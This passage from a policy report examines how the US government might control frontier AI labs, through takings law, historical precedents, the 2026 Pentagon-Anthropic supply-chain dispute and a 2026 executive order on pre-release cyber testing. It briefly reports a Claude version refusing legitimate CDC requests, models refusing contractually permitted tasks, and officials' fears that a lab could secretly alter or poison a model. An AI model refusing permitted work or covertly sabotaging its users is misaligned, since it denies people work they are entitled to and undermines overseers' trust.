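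Leased computing power may be the weakest part of a lab's claim to compensation. If the government requisitioned a cloud company's data center, it would owe the company payment, but a lab with a contract to use the data center might get nothing. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), a firm had a contract to buy steel plate at a good price until the government requisitioned the steelmaker's whole output. The Supreme Court held that the government had frustrated the contract without taking it, and owed the buyer nothing. A lab that leased a particular building would have a stronger case than one that bought computing as a service. If the government instead took over the lab itself, it would inherit the lab's bills. jhallard puts labs' commitments to buy computing power in the billions or tens of billions of dollars.

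Restricting what a lab may release would cost the government much less than taking ownership of the lab. Courts seldom treat a regulation as a taking that requires compensation unless it destroys most of a property's value or upsets what investors could reasonably expect. Officials therefore have a strong financial reason to control a lab without owning it, as the soft nationalization model predicts.

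### Nuclear secrets

No company was selling atomic energy in 1942, so the Manhattan Project did not have to take over an existing industry, buy out owners or keep customers satisfied. The Army paid for everything and hired private contractors to do much of the work. DuPont, for example, built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. Aschenbrenner's scenario requires a way to make rich, competing companies stop competing, and the Manhattan Project offers no precedent for that.

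After the war, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a state monopoly by law, giving a civilian commission ownership of the country's fissionable material and the plants that produced it. The act also created a class of secrets called Restricted Data, which covered information about making atomic weapons and using nuclear material. This information is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private scientist thinks of it without government help.

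The government's monopoly on civilian nuclear work lasted eight years. By 1954, officials wanted private investment in nuclear power and worried that Britain and the Soviet Union would build reactors first. A new act let companies own and operate reactors under license, but the government owned the fuel until 1964. It never gave up control of weapons, which had no commercial market.

The secrecy rules were harder to enforce on outsiders. In 1979 the government persuaded a judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case six months later, after similar information appeared elsewhere.

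### The long fight over encryption

Cryptography is a closer match for AI because its products are software and ideas. It was almost entirely a government field until the 1970s. Leung's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Who will govern artificial intelligence?* (2019), traces how the NSA lost control of the field.

In 1976 the Stanford researchers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way for strangers to exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. Anyone could then use strong encryption, including the foreign governments whose messages the NSA wanted to read. The agency tried to contain the research. It told an official at the National Science Foundation, which funded much of the work, that federal law gave the NSA exclusive control over the subject. When he challenged the claim, the agency backed down and offered to review grant proposals instead. An NSA employee warned the organizers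 of a conference that their speakers might break the law, but the conference went ahead. In 1978 the agency tried to block two patents but retreated after public protests. The next year its director, Bobby Ray Inman, argued that encryption research should be secret from birth, like nuclear data.

Inman had more success with a voluntary arrangement. Many academics agreed to show the NSA their papers before publication, and the agency suggested changes to fewer than 10% of them. The NSA once demanded that Xerox suppress a paper by its employee Ralph Merkle. Xerox complied, but a reviewer leaked the paper online, and the NSA withdrew its demand.

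Export licenses were a stronger tool. Companies could sell strong encryption at home but usually only weak encryption abroad. They often could not find out in advance whether a product would get a license. The government could classify its reasons for a refusal, and companies could not appeal. Many companies therefore built a single version weak enough to export, so American customers also got weaker security. If AI labs expected similar export orders on their models, they might design every model to satisfy the strictest likely rule.

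The Clinton administration tried to get around the conflict in 1993 with the Clipper chip, which would encrypt calls but let the government recover the keys. In a poll, 80% of respondents opposed it. Companies sold fewer than 8,000 devices, apart from the 9,000 that the Justice Department had agreed to buy.

Meanwhile, foreign companies were selling strong encryption, and American companies complained of lost sales. Daniel Bernstein, a researcher who wanted to publish an encryption program, argued in court that the export rules violated his freedom of speech. He won before a district court and a panel of appeals judges, but the appeals court then agreed to rehear the case, so the panel's ruling never became binding precedent. The government loosened the rules in 1998 and again in January 2000, which largely ended the dispute. A 2016 survey found 865 encryption products on sale worldwide,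 546 of them from outside the United States.

The NSA lost the public fight but kept working with companies in private, so anyone looking only at laws and licenses would have concluded that state control had ended. Leung cites a Reuters report that the agency paid the security company RSA $10 million to make a weak random-number generator the default in its products.

This precedent suggests that officials will struggle to keep control of AI that people can copy and run cheaply. It is less informative about frontier training, which, unlike Diffie and Hellman's work, requires large data centers and scarce chips. Officials can also find a large data center more easily than an individual mathematician working on a new idea.

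### States, firms and researchers

Leung also studied aerospace and biotechnology to find a pattern in how governments, companies and researchers deal with a technology that matters to both the economy and national security. In the pattern she describes, the state pays for much of the early research and academics make many of the breakthroughs. Once products appear, companies take over the funding and the innovation. The government then depends on them for the best technology and becomes more willing to pass laws that restrict them, especially to stop the technology from spreading abroad. Researchers lose influence as the work moves from basic science to products.

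The shift to private funding and innovation is clear in her cases. The reasons for new restrictions varied. Fear of China led Congress to tighten rules on satellite exports, and the anthrax attacks of 2001 led to new rules for biotechnology. Her evidence on public opinion was inconclusive.

In 2019 she predicted that AI companies would face more legal limits and more pressure to serve national defense, and that officials would use tools such as export controls. The export order on Fable 5 fits that prediction well. She also expected the industry to split between companies that refuse military work on ethical grounds and companies that accept it. This second prediction has been too simple so far, since Anthropic both fought the Pentagon over two uses of its models and sent engineers to the NSA.

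Her model is better at predicting what governments will attempt than whether they will succeed. In cryptography, the government became more willing to restrict companies over two decades but still lost the main dispute. In the periods she covers, it exerted control over all three technologies mainly through funding, contracts and rules on exports or research, and never took over a whole industry. She chose technologies that resemble AI in their economic and military value, so they are arguably a fairer comparison than railroads or steel, but there are only three.

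### What makes a technology strategic

Officials often justify intervention by calling a technology "strategic". Ding and Dafoe (2020), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, define the word with a formula:

Strategic level of asset = Importance × Externality × Nationalization

Importance is the asset's economic or military value. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the company or military service making the decision, so the decision maker gives it too little weight. "Nationalization" here is the extent to which those effects help or harm one country relative to its rivals, not state ownership.

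Because the formula multiplies the factors, an asset that scores zero on any of them is not strategic. Machine guns are important, but most countries can easily make or buy them, so their governments have no special problem to solve. An international fusion experiment may be important and too costly for any company, but its benefits would go to every country.

Ding and Dafoe describe three kinds of externality:

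- **Cumulative:** high barriers to entry protect whoever is ahead, as with aircraft engines.
- **Infrastructure:** benefits spread through the whole economy or military, as they did with railroads between 1850 and 1890.
- **Dependency:** a country relies on a few suppliers that someone could cut off, as Germany relied on Chilean nitrates for explosives in 1914.

They consider the infrastructure kind the most central to AI, since companies cannot capture most of the benefits of a technology that improves many industries. Frontier AI also fits the other two kinds. Training costs keep most newcomers out, and a military that builds its operations around one lab's model has a dependency problem even though the supplier is American.

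In an invented example, frontier AI scores 0.9 for importance, 0.8 for externality and 0.7 for rivalry between nations, which gives it a strategic level of about 0.50. If Chinese labs could quickly copy American labs' advances, the rivalry score might fall to 0.2 and the strategic level to about 0.14. The technology would be just as important, but supporting American labs would do less for the US lead.

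The formula measures how much attention an asset needs from the government. A high score does not mean that the government should take the asset over, and Ding and Dafoe warn against basing policy on the label alone. They suggest that nuclear weapons may score low on externality because states already make the decisions about them. Takeovers also need not coincide with high ratings. Wilson took over the railroads 27 years after the period in which Ding and Dafoe rate them as highly strategic, and a wartime freight jam explains the takeover better than the technology's long-term value does.

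The formula also leaves out much of what alarmed officials in 2026. When criminals use a lab's model to attack a hospital, the lab does not pay for all the damage. That is an externality, but it fits none of the three kinds. Ding and Dafoe do say their list is open to additions.

The different kinds can also call for opposite policies. Export controls on chipmaking equipment exploit China's dependence on American suppliers, but they also reduce those suppliers' sales and help competitors in Europe and Japan catch up. Restricting exports of an AI model involves a similar tradeoff, because a lab that loses foreign customers has less money for its next model.

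### Intel and shares in the labs

The Intel deal resulted from the company's weakness. Intel was losing money, and the government had promised it grants under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law to bring chip manufacturing back to the United States. In August 2025 Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive resign, met him, and within weeks announced that the government would take shares in return for the grants. The government put in $8.9 billion for about 9.9% of the common stock, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. Other accounts give $11.1 billion because they include $2.2 billion in grants that Intel had already received.

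The Intel deal gives the government a financial interest in the company but little formal say in how it operates. The government got no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. However, it can buy more shares if Intel gives up majority ownership of its factories, which discourages a sale that officials would dislike.

In June 2026 officials held preliminary talks with large AI companies about a similar arrangement, in which the companies would voluntarily give the government shares, as Thubron reported in *US government could take a stake in OpenAI as Trump explores AI equity plan*. The returns could pay for public programs, perhaps including a dividend for American households. Trump told reporters that "pieces" of AI companies could go to the public in a kind of partnership, and that his team would look into it.

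The stated motive was to share the gains from AI, and security played little part. The idea came partly from the industry. Sam Altman reportedly raised it with Trump in 2025, and in April 2026 OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. Stan (2026) reports in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* that Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the public to have half, and notes that no legal mechanism existed for the plan.

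By July, OpenAI had reportedly discussed giving the US government a 5% stake (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*). A source told Reuters that month that Anthropic had not discussed government ownership with the administration. At OpenAI's November valuation, the 5% stake would be worth $62.5 billion, or roughly $180 per American.

No transfer of shares seems to have followed. CoinGape reported that when TIME asked Trump in the autumn about taking stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he said "I might". He had more leverage over Intel, which was waiting for federal money. OpenAI could still raise $11 billion from private investors in November, although it had cut the round's target from at least $30 billion to $15–20 billion.

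If private money ran short, a government stake could come with much more control. jhallard describes a "bailout trap" in which a lab can't meet its commitments to buy computing power. The government guarantees them because a default would hurt the cloud companies and the wider economy. In return, it asks for board seats and classified work, which would give security officials a way to influence the lab.

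### How far the comparisons go

Frontier AI resembles each precedent in some way. The economy increasingly depends on it, as it once depended on railroads. Like nuclear technology, it requires a scarce physical input, in this case advanced chips, which are hard to make and relatively easy to track. A few large companies supply it, as was the case with steel. Its products are as easy to copy as encryption software. Like Intel, the labs need enormous amounts of capital.

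Frontier AI differs from these earlier cases in ways that mostly make a takeover harder. A railroad's track stays where it is, and the government could run the trains with the same managers and methods. The steel mills seized in April 1952 had to keep making the same steel as before. A frontier lab has to keep inventing, so control over today's model is worth little without the people who would build the next one. The nuclear program had such people too, but the government had recruited them itself and didn't have to consider shareholders or hundreds of millions of consumers.

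Another difference is that the government took control of the railroads, the steel mills and atomic technology during wars, while in 2026 the United States and China are rivals at peace. In peacetime, the government required licenses for cryptography and took a passive stake in Intel. This pattern favors the gradual model for as long as peace lasts, but it is little evidence of what would happen in a war over Taiwan.

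Five cases can't show how often such takeovers happen. Three of them involved takeovers, but that 60% rate is unreliable because writers remember dramatic interventions more than industries the government left alone. Even if the five had been drawn at random from all strategic industries, a standard 95% confidence interval would run from about 15% to 95%. A fair count would need to include cases such as Avtex, the only producer in 1988 of a rayon fiber that American missiles and rockets needed. When the company announced that it was closing, officials negotiated a deal to keep it open, Ding and Dafoe report. The count would also need to include the 20 technologies that the Pentagon's annual plans listed as critical between 1989 and 1992. A later review found that the many lists of this kind from that era had little formal effect on federal technology policy.

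## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, 2026

In early 2026 the Pentagon tried to make Anthropic give up its say over how the military uses its models. Officials threatened to compel the company under the Defense Production Act, then banned it as a security risk. Anthropic sued in two courts. One struck down almost everything the officials had done, but the other upheld a narrower ban that still keeps Anthropic out of Pentagon work.

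### From trusted supplier to supply-chain risk

American intelligence and defense agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on August 27 in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the facts that neither side disputes. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the company won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

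Anthropic's terms for the military allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. They ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without a human decision. These two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing the terms.

In the fall of 2025, during talks about a new military platform called GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two limits. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that existing law did not account for what AI can do with information about Americans, and that Claude was not reliable enough to run weapons by itself. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful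 use" clause in all its contracts for AI services.

The two sides disagreed about who should decide whether the military could use a model in ways that its developer thought unsafe but that the law allowed or left unclear. The Pentagon was not asking for permission to break the law. Anthropic thought the law allowed too much, while Hegseth thought that a supplier with its own limits had a veto over military decisions.

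Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree to all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from every federal agency. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. Using the Act would imply that the government needed Claude, which conflicted with designating Anthropic a risk.

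Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and some others to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that his department would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He also barred every military contractor from "any commercial activity" with the company, hours before the United States went to war with Iran.

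Officials produced the formal justification the following week. On March 2, Emil Michael, who had led the negotiations with Amodei, signed a four-page memo on the risk. Hegseth made the designation official on March 3. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." On March 5 the department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

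More than 100 worried corporate customers contacted Anthropic. One partner moved a Food and Drug Administration project to a rival's model. If all the measures stood, Anthropic expected to lose 50–100% of its revenue from defense-related clients, and billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. The Pentagon's agreement was worth far less, so most of the expected loss came from other customers the government could scare away.

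### What the Defense Production Act allows

Hegseth never carried out the threat to use the Defense Production Act (DPA). But scenarios often rely on this law, so its limits matter beyond this case.

Title I of the act contains the two powers behind Hastings-Woodhouse's legal route to a single project. A priority order makes a company accept a government contract and fill it before its other orders, and an allocation reserves resources such as a data center's computing time. Before officials can control the general civilian market for a material, the president must find that it is scarce and essential to national defense. Anyone who willfully disobeys a valid order faces a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison or both. (Biden's 2023 reporting duties for AI labs used a different part of the act.)

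Whether these powers could compel a company to change or hand over a model depends on what officials demand.

| Demand | Argument for the government | Argument for the lab |
|---|---|---|
| Serve the military before other customers | This is the ordinary use of a priority order | The lab could mainly dispute price and delivery |
| Supply the same model without the two limits | The limits are contract terms, so nobody has to build anything new | Commerce Department rules let a supplier refuse a buyer who rejects its regular terms of sale |
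| Retrain the model so that it refuses less | In 2020 Trump used the act to order General Motors to make ventilators | The rules also let a supplier refuse to provide something it does not sell, and General Motors was already preparing to make ventilators |
| Hand over the weights | The act's definition of materials includes technical information that goes with a product | An order for a company's output does not entitle the buyer to its means of production |

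A lab could also argue that a government order to retrain its model violates its right to free speech. If the model's answers, or the choices engineers make in shaping them, count as expression, the order would force the company to express something it rejects.

Hegseth threatened to demand Claude without the limits. The legality of that demand is harder to judge than that of forced retraining. The government could argue that it only wanted to delete two clauses, and Anthropic could respond that all its military contracts had contained them. But Anthropic's military terms were already looser than its commercial ones, so a judge might doubt that they were "regular" terms.

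Deleting the clauses might also have achieved less than Hegseth wanted. A model can refuse a task because of its training, even if the contract permits it. Anthropic also has to train a replacement to update a deployed Claude model, rather than patch it like ordinary software, so the Pentagon would have needed Anthropic's engineers again for every new version.

Congress has to renew most of the act periodically, including the power to issue priority orders and allocations. The renewal it passed in 2018 ran until September 30, 2025, so Hegseth's threat in February 2026 depended on a later extension. A scenario in which a president uses the act in 2028 or 2029 also depends on Congress continuing to renew it. Congress could use any renewal to exempt AI models or to cover them explicitly.

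### Two supply-chain laws and two results

Hegseth based the designation on two laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. It filed both cases on March 9.

Section 3252 of the military code dates from a 2010 effort to protect sensitive military systems from sabotage. It lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as those used for intelligence, command or weapons, to reduce supply chain risk. The law defines this as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, add harmful functions or "otherwise subvert" it. Before excluding a supplier, the secretary must consult procurement officials, find in writing that no less intrusive measure would work, and explain the decision to Congress.

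Section 4713 of the procurement code, enacted by the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, lets the head of any federal agency exclude a supplier from that agency's technology purchases. The agency must normally warn the company and let it respond, but can act first in an urgent case. The section's definition of supply chain risk covers "any person", not just an adversary, and includes those who might "otherwise manipulate" a product.

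| Date in 2026 | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|
| March 26 | Federal district court in San Francisco | Suspends Trump's order, Hegseth's order and the section 3252 designation |
| April 8 | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit | Refuses to suspend the section 4713 designation |
| August 27 | Federal district court in San Francisco | Rules the measures before it unlawful and approves a permanent injunction |
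| September 25 | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit | Upholds the section 4713 designation, 2–1 |

In San Francisco, Lin ruled that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and that they had given the company no chance to respond first. She also ruled that Anthropic did not fit the definition in section 3252. Congress had written that law to stop covert sabotage, whereas Anthropic had openly insisted on contract terms.

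The Pentagon had also broken its own rules, which require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, while he was still negotiating with Anthropic. Nobody recorded which less intrusive measures officials had considered. Government lawyers conceded that no statute supported the ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic.

The government's account of the danger changed during the case. On March 17 Michael declared that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during a military operation. After Anthropic showed that it had no access to models on military systems, the government argued instead that the company might secretly "poison" a future version. At a hearing, government lawyers said AI models are too large and opaque for the Pentagon to check the way it checks hardware, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic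 were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). That may be true, but it applies to every lab's models, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other models of its kind.

Anthropic lost one argument that matters for the scenario models. It claimed, citing *Youngstown*, that Trump had no power to order every agency to stop using its products, but Lin found that the company had not shown this. A president apparently has more freedom to tell agencies what not to buy than to seize private steel mills, which was the issue in *Youngstown*.

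The appeals court in Washington considered only section 4713. In April it left the designation in place. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

In the September ruling, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered authorized and necessary. The majority did not doubt the company's good intentions but held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority also rejected Anthropic's free-speech and due-process claims.

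Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

The two laws are worded differently, which explains part of the split. A court can find that Anthropic is not an adversary but does manipulate its product, if it reads "manipulate" broadly enough. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that the majority took the word to mean "arrange, operate, or control". But every developer arranges and controls its own product. Anthropic argues that this reading turns a law about hostile foreigners into one that covers practically every government contractor. The objection is serious because all the leading labs train their models to refuse some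 requests, so on this reading the Pentagon could exclude any of them.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the appeals court to rehear the case, either with the same three judges or with the full court. The government opposed the request on November 18, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The court had not decided by November 20. That day, Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

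For now, the Pentagon can refuse to buy from Anthropic, and its contractors cannot use Claude in their work for the department. MeriTalk explained after the spring rulings that contractors can still use Claude for all other work and that other federal agencies can still buy it. The remaining ban therefore costs Anthropic much less than Hegseth's original order would have. The Pentagon said in September that it had stopped using the company's products.

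### What the other labs did

Anthropic's competitors were ready to replace it. The Pentagon had already chosen models from Google, OpenAI and xAI for GenAI.mil. At the February meeting, Hegseth told Amodei that other vendors had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. On their face, these terms were close to what Anthropic had asked for. In a leaked internal memo described in Lin's order, Amodei dismissed the deal's technical safeguards as "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the Pentagon of lying about them.

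The effect of OpenAI's terms depends on who interprets them. If a contract bans illegal surveillance but lets the Pentagon decide what is illegal, it adds little to an "any lawful use" clause. If OpenAI can withdraw its model when it disagrees, the company has the kind of veto that Hegseth said he would never accept. Hegseth's January order makes the first arrangement more likely because it requires an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract.

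Many people in the industry opposed the ban even though their companies stood to gain from it. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity. Trade associations such as TechNet also filed in support, telling Lin's court that their members feared similar treatment without any prior findings or process. Even a lab that had agreed to every government demand could see that it might be treated the same way in a later dispute.

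Hegseth did not get what he wanted from Anthropic, but he showed every other supplier what could happen if they refused. The threat is strongest against companies that depend on military sales or on customers who do. A lab that earns nearly all its money from consumers could afford to lose the Pentagon's business, but perhaps not the cloud companies and other partners that hold defense contracts. Hegseth's unlawful order to contractors was therefore more dangerous to Anthropic than the lawful exclusion.

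### Did the gradual model predict this?

As Cheng and Katzke predicted, officials responded to a clash of interests with policy levers instead of a takeover. They used a contract deadline and procurement law, and left Anthropic's owners and managers in place. The Cairo Review's essay matches the dispute more closely, since it includes military dependence on a lab as a trigger, but it was published in June, after the dispute, so it doesn't count as a prediction.

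The kind of measure the Pentagon used is more surprising, because the designation pushed a lab away from the government, while most of the measures on Cheng and Katzke's list bring a lab closer. The Pentagon gained no say over what Anthropic trains or releases, and it lost a supplier whose model Hegseth had just praised. Anthropic's classified work had been moving it toward the operational integration stage of control, and the designation reversed this in much of the military.

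The Pentagon could exclude Anthropic without badly hurting the military because it had alternatives. If Claude had been a year ahead of every other model, exclusion would have done serious harm, and an order under the DPA would have looked more attractive. In *AI 2027* one lab has a clear lead, but the real labs were nearly level. A widening gap between them would make compulsion more likely.

### Security, bargaining or hostility

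Officials presented the ban as a security measure. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, makes a good case that a vendor that can withhold, alter or put conditions on critical technology creates an operational risk even if it doesn't intend sabotage. Officials had some grounds for concern. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic helped fix the problem. An Anthropic executive also questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, although Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

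But the two limits had been in place for about two years, during which the Pentagon gave Anthropic clearances and contracts. Lin found no record of a supply-chain concern before the ultimatum. Officials also planned to keep using the supposedly dangerous product for six months. According to news reports she cites, the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, began deploying Mythos in April.

The deadline, the contradictory threats and Michael's March 4 email all make sense if the dispute was mainly about bargaining. Officials might also have thought it worthwhile to punish Anthropic just to get better terms from everyone else. But Trump acted before the deadline passed and declared that the government would never do business with the company again, which gave Anthropic little reason to concede. Government lawyers later said they feared secret changes to the model regardless of the contract's terms.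 Lin concluded from this that accepting the terms on February 27 would not have saved the company.

Political hostility explains the breadth of the measures much better. Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", and Michael's memo listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown. The housing finance agency had no military reason to stop using Claude. But hostility alone doesn't explain the timing, because the administration had disagreed publicly with Anthropic throughout 2025 and kept signing contracts with it.

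The most plausible explanation is that the dispute began because Hegseth wanted to end suppliers' vetoes, and that anger at Anthropic's public defiance made the punishment far broader than the dispute required. Security needs could explain the narrow exclusion that remains. The September ruling does little to establish the Pentagon's motives, because the majority decided that the designation could stand without any bad intent by Anthropic and deferred to the Pentagon's judgment of the risk.

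The most useful new evidence would be the full text of OpenAI's contract. If it gives OpenAI the same power to refuse that Anthropic wanted, security can't explain why the Pentagon treated the two companies so differently. Internal messages from before February 24 would show whether anyone worried about sabotage before the dispute became public. If Anthropic accepted the "any lawful use" clause and officials immediately lifted the designation, that would support the view that the designation was a bargaining tactic. If another supplier privately insisted on similar limits and the Pentagon bought elsewhere without a ban or a boycott, that would strongly suggest the Pentagon punished Anthropic for speaking publicly.

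## The June 2026 executive order and the export order on Claude Fable 5

While the Pentagon fought Anthropic over how the military could use Claude, other officials began to worry about what other users could do with it. The administration had come into office promising to free AI companies from regulation, but by the end of June 2026 it was testing models before release and approving some of their first users, and it had forced one model off the market for 18 days.

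### From reporting duties to voluntary testing

In October 2023, an executive order from President Biden required labs to report on frontier models to the federal government for the first time. The order relied on a part of the Defense Production Act meant for industry surveys. A company had to tell the government if it was training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, which was more than any known model had needed at the time. It also had to explain how it protected the model's weights and share the results of its safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report them too. Officials could not use these requirements to stop a release.

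President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that his administration considered the testing requirement overly burdensome. The repeal counts against any version of the gradual model in which control only grows. The reporting duties had lasted about 15 months, and no equivalent federal duty seems to have replaced them.

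Voluntary testing continued after the change of president. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed in August 2024 to let CAISI's predecessor test their models before release, and CAISI later renegotiated those agreements to fit the new administration's directives, as Particle.news' *U.S. Will Test Frontier AI Before Release as Security Reviews Expand* reports. On May 5, 2026, the Commerce Department announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described this as a sharp change from the White House's earlier emphasis on rapid innovation without guardrails. Hale's *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (2026) reports that Meta had still not signed in late June, when the White House publicly urged it to join.

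### How Mythos changed the White House's position

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, could exploit flaws in major operating systems and applications without human help. Anthropic planned to add another 70 organizations to the 50 or so that already had access, but the White House opposed the expansion around the end of April. Officials cited national security, but they were also worried about their own access, because they doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both its partners and the government. It was unclear whether the White House had any legal authority to limit who could use the model.

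In the same week, the Office of the National Cyber Director met with technology companies and trade groups to discuss the security risks of Mythos and similar models. According to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026), officials were considering a plan to make the Pentagon test models before federal, state or local governments used them.

They also drafted an executive order. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that infighting over how restrictive and mandatory to make it delayed it for weeks. The Next Web describes a draft with a mandatory 90-day review before release. Trump canceled a signing ceremony on May 21 because he feared the order would weaken America's lead in AI. The version he signed on June 2 made the review voluntary and cut it to at most 30 days.

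Anthropic released Fable 5 in June and had reached version 5.2 by mid-November, an average of about 80 days between versions. A full 30-day review of each version would take up more than a third of that time. With a 90-day review, Anthropic would have had to submit each version before releasing the previous one.

### Executive Order 14409

Much of the June order, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, concerns ordinary cyber defense. Agencies have to secure their own systems, and the Treasury has to set up a clearinghouse in which companies and officials coordinate the search for software flaws and the patches for them. Section 3 covers frontier models, and its process runs as follows:

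1. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop a classified benchmark, a set of tests that measures a model's ability to carry out advanced cyber operations. They also set a threshold.
2. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides whether a model crosses the threshold. If it does, it is a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer may give the government access to the model for up to 30 days.
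4. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners", who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The order places the 30 days before a model's release to trusted partners, though many news reports described them as a delay before public release. The order does not limit how long those partners may have the model to themselves, so a lab that went through the whole process could wait much longer than 30 days to sell its model to the public. The benchmark also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone design a biological virus would fall outside it.

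Section 3(c) bars anyone from reading the section as authorizing a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This is narrower than a ban on licensing, because officials can still block a model under another law. Section 5 preserves agencies' existing statutory powers and prevents companies from enforcing the order in court, so a lab that officials blocked under export law could not win a lawsuit by citing Section 3(c).

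The order does not penalize labs that stay out, but Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, warn clients of the law firm Skadden that these labs may be at a disadvantage when they seek government contracts or early access to other developers' models. They also point out that the Biden White House obtained voluntary testing commitments from labs in 2023, so Trump's order partly continues a practice he had criticized.

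Classifying the benchmark is reasonable because a foreign intelligence service could use it to work out which attacks the government can detect. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepts this but objects that Congress gets no unclassified summary and the Government Accountability Office has no role. Outsiders can't tell whether the NSA applies the same threshold to every company. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) adds that the NSA's director both helps set the standard and judges whether a model meets it. It proposes that federally funded research centers such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory check the assessments, and that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners.

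### Whether the benchmark exists and who has used it

The order gave officials 60 days, until August 1. A White House official told reporters that the voluntary framework was complete by then, but the official would not reveal its contents or when companies would start to use it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The benchmark and the threshold are classified. The White House decided to share the unclassified framework only with the companies taking part, which include OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia, according to the AI Now Institute.

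The official's statement is decent evidence that the framework exists but weaker evidence that the benchmark works, because agencies can agree on a procedure well before they have reliable tests for it.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the first model OpenAI rated "critical" for cyber capabilities, is the clearest case of a model that has gone through the process. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reports that Sam Altman confirmed the review in September and stressed that it was voluntary, adding, "But we of course did it." Given OpenAI's rating, the NSA very likely designated Astra a covered frontier model, but neither side seems to have confirmed this. The government has not published a list of the models it has reviewed.

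### The order of June 12

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, a week after Trump signed the executive order and long before the framework was ready. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few trusted partners could use it, for defensive work.

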